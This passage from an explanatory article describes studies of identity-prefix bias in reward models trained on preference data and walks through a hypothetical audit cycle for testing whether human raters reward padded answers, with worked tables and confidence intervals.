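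A reward model trained on legal advice from Reddit preferred the "woman" version to the "man" version about 90% of the time, and to the version without a prefix 98.8% of the time. The researchers also tested whether a prefix could outweigh quality. The model normally agreed with Reddit users' preferences 79% of the time, but this fell to about 61% when the less popular answer began with "I am a woman." and the other had no prefix.

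The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit posts tended to prefer "I am black" to "I am white", while models trained on a dataset from Anthropic tended to do the reverse. The original language models differed in their preferences before this training, but those trained on the Reddit data mostly had the same preferences afterwards. This suggests that the preference data contributed more to the bias than the original models did.

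Kumar and colleagues made three copies of each training example, adding randomly chosen prefixes but keeping the preferred answer the same. After this training, the models relied much less on the prefixes and lost little accuracy. Training with race prefixes also reduced reliance on gender prefixes, and vice versa, though less than training with the type of prefix being tested.

### Are the raters to blame?

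A biased reward model doesn't prove that its raters were biased. The "preferences" in the Reddit data are upvotes from ordinary users, who never compared identical answers with different prefixes. The model may have turned a weak pattern in their votes into a strong rule. The collection that Bharadwaj and colleagues examined also includes AI-generated labels.

To find the source of a bias, a developer can give the same pairs to the raters and the reward model. If the raters ignore padding but the model favours it, the developer should change the training data or the model rather than retrain the raters. If both favour padding, fixing only the model would not be enough, because the raters would still reward padding when they evaluated the finished chatbot.

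This test has to use raters from the team that supplied the labels, because a new group may have different habits. Even the same raters may notice a cue more easily when the two answers are otherwise alike.

### An audit cycle for one rating team

Suppose a developer suspects that a team of 20 raters rewards padding. It could run one cycle of testing and correction as follows:

1. **Measure the bias.** Each rater judges 40 pairs of comparisons, weeks apart. One comparison sets a stronger answer against a weaker one. The other is the same, except that the weaker answer contains extra sentences that independent readers agree add nothing.
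2. **Make one change.** A random half of the team receives a new instruction: "Choose the answer that helps the user more, and give no credit for repetition." The other half keeps the old instructions. If the developer also changed the layout, it couldn't tell which change had worked.
3. **Test again with fresh pairs.** New material prevents raters from repeating remembered answers. The group with the old instructions shows how much the results would have changed anyway, through practice or luck.
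4. **Check accuracy.** Each group judges 400 planted comparisons with known answers. The longer answer is right in half of them and the shorter one in the other half.

The paired tests might give these results:

| | Pairs | Chose the weaker answer only when padded | Chose it only when unpadded | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole team at the start | 800 | 120 | 48 | 9.0 points |
| Old instructions, fresh pairs | 400 | 58 | 24 | 8.5 points |
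| New instructions, fresh pairs | 400 | 36 | 26 | 2.5 points |

The new instruction appears to reduce the effect of padding by 6 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 11.8 points, and the real uncertainty is larger because each rater judged many pairs. The developer should probably repeat the test before relying on the result.

The planted comparisons show whether the raters have started to favour short answers instead:

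| | Longer answer is right | Shorter answer is right | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old instructions | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| New instructions | 78% | 76% | 77% |

The new group does about equally well on both kinds of comparison, which is a good sign. Scores of 66% and 88% would have given the same overall accuracy of 77%, but would have meant that one bias had replaced another.

A one-point fall in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But with 400 items per group, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 7 points to a rise of about 5. Narrowing that range to 3 points either side of the estimate would take roughly 1,500 items per group. The developer should decide before the test how large a fall it would accept, so that it isn't tempted to excuse a bad result.

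If the change holds up, the whole team can adopt the instruction. The developer can then train one reward model on labels collected under the old instructions and another on labels collected under the new ones, and test both on the padded pairs. If the second model still scores the padded answers higher, the developer should change the model's training data in the next cycle rather than the raters' instructions.
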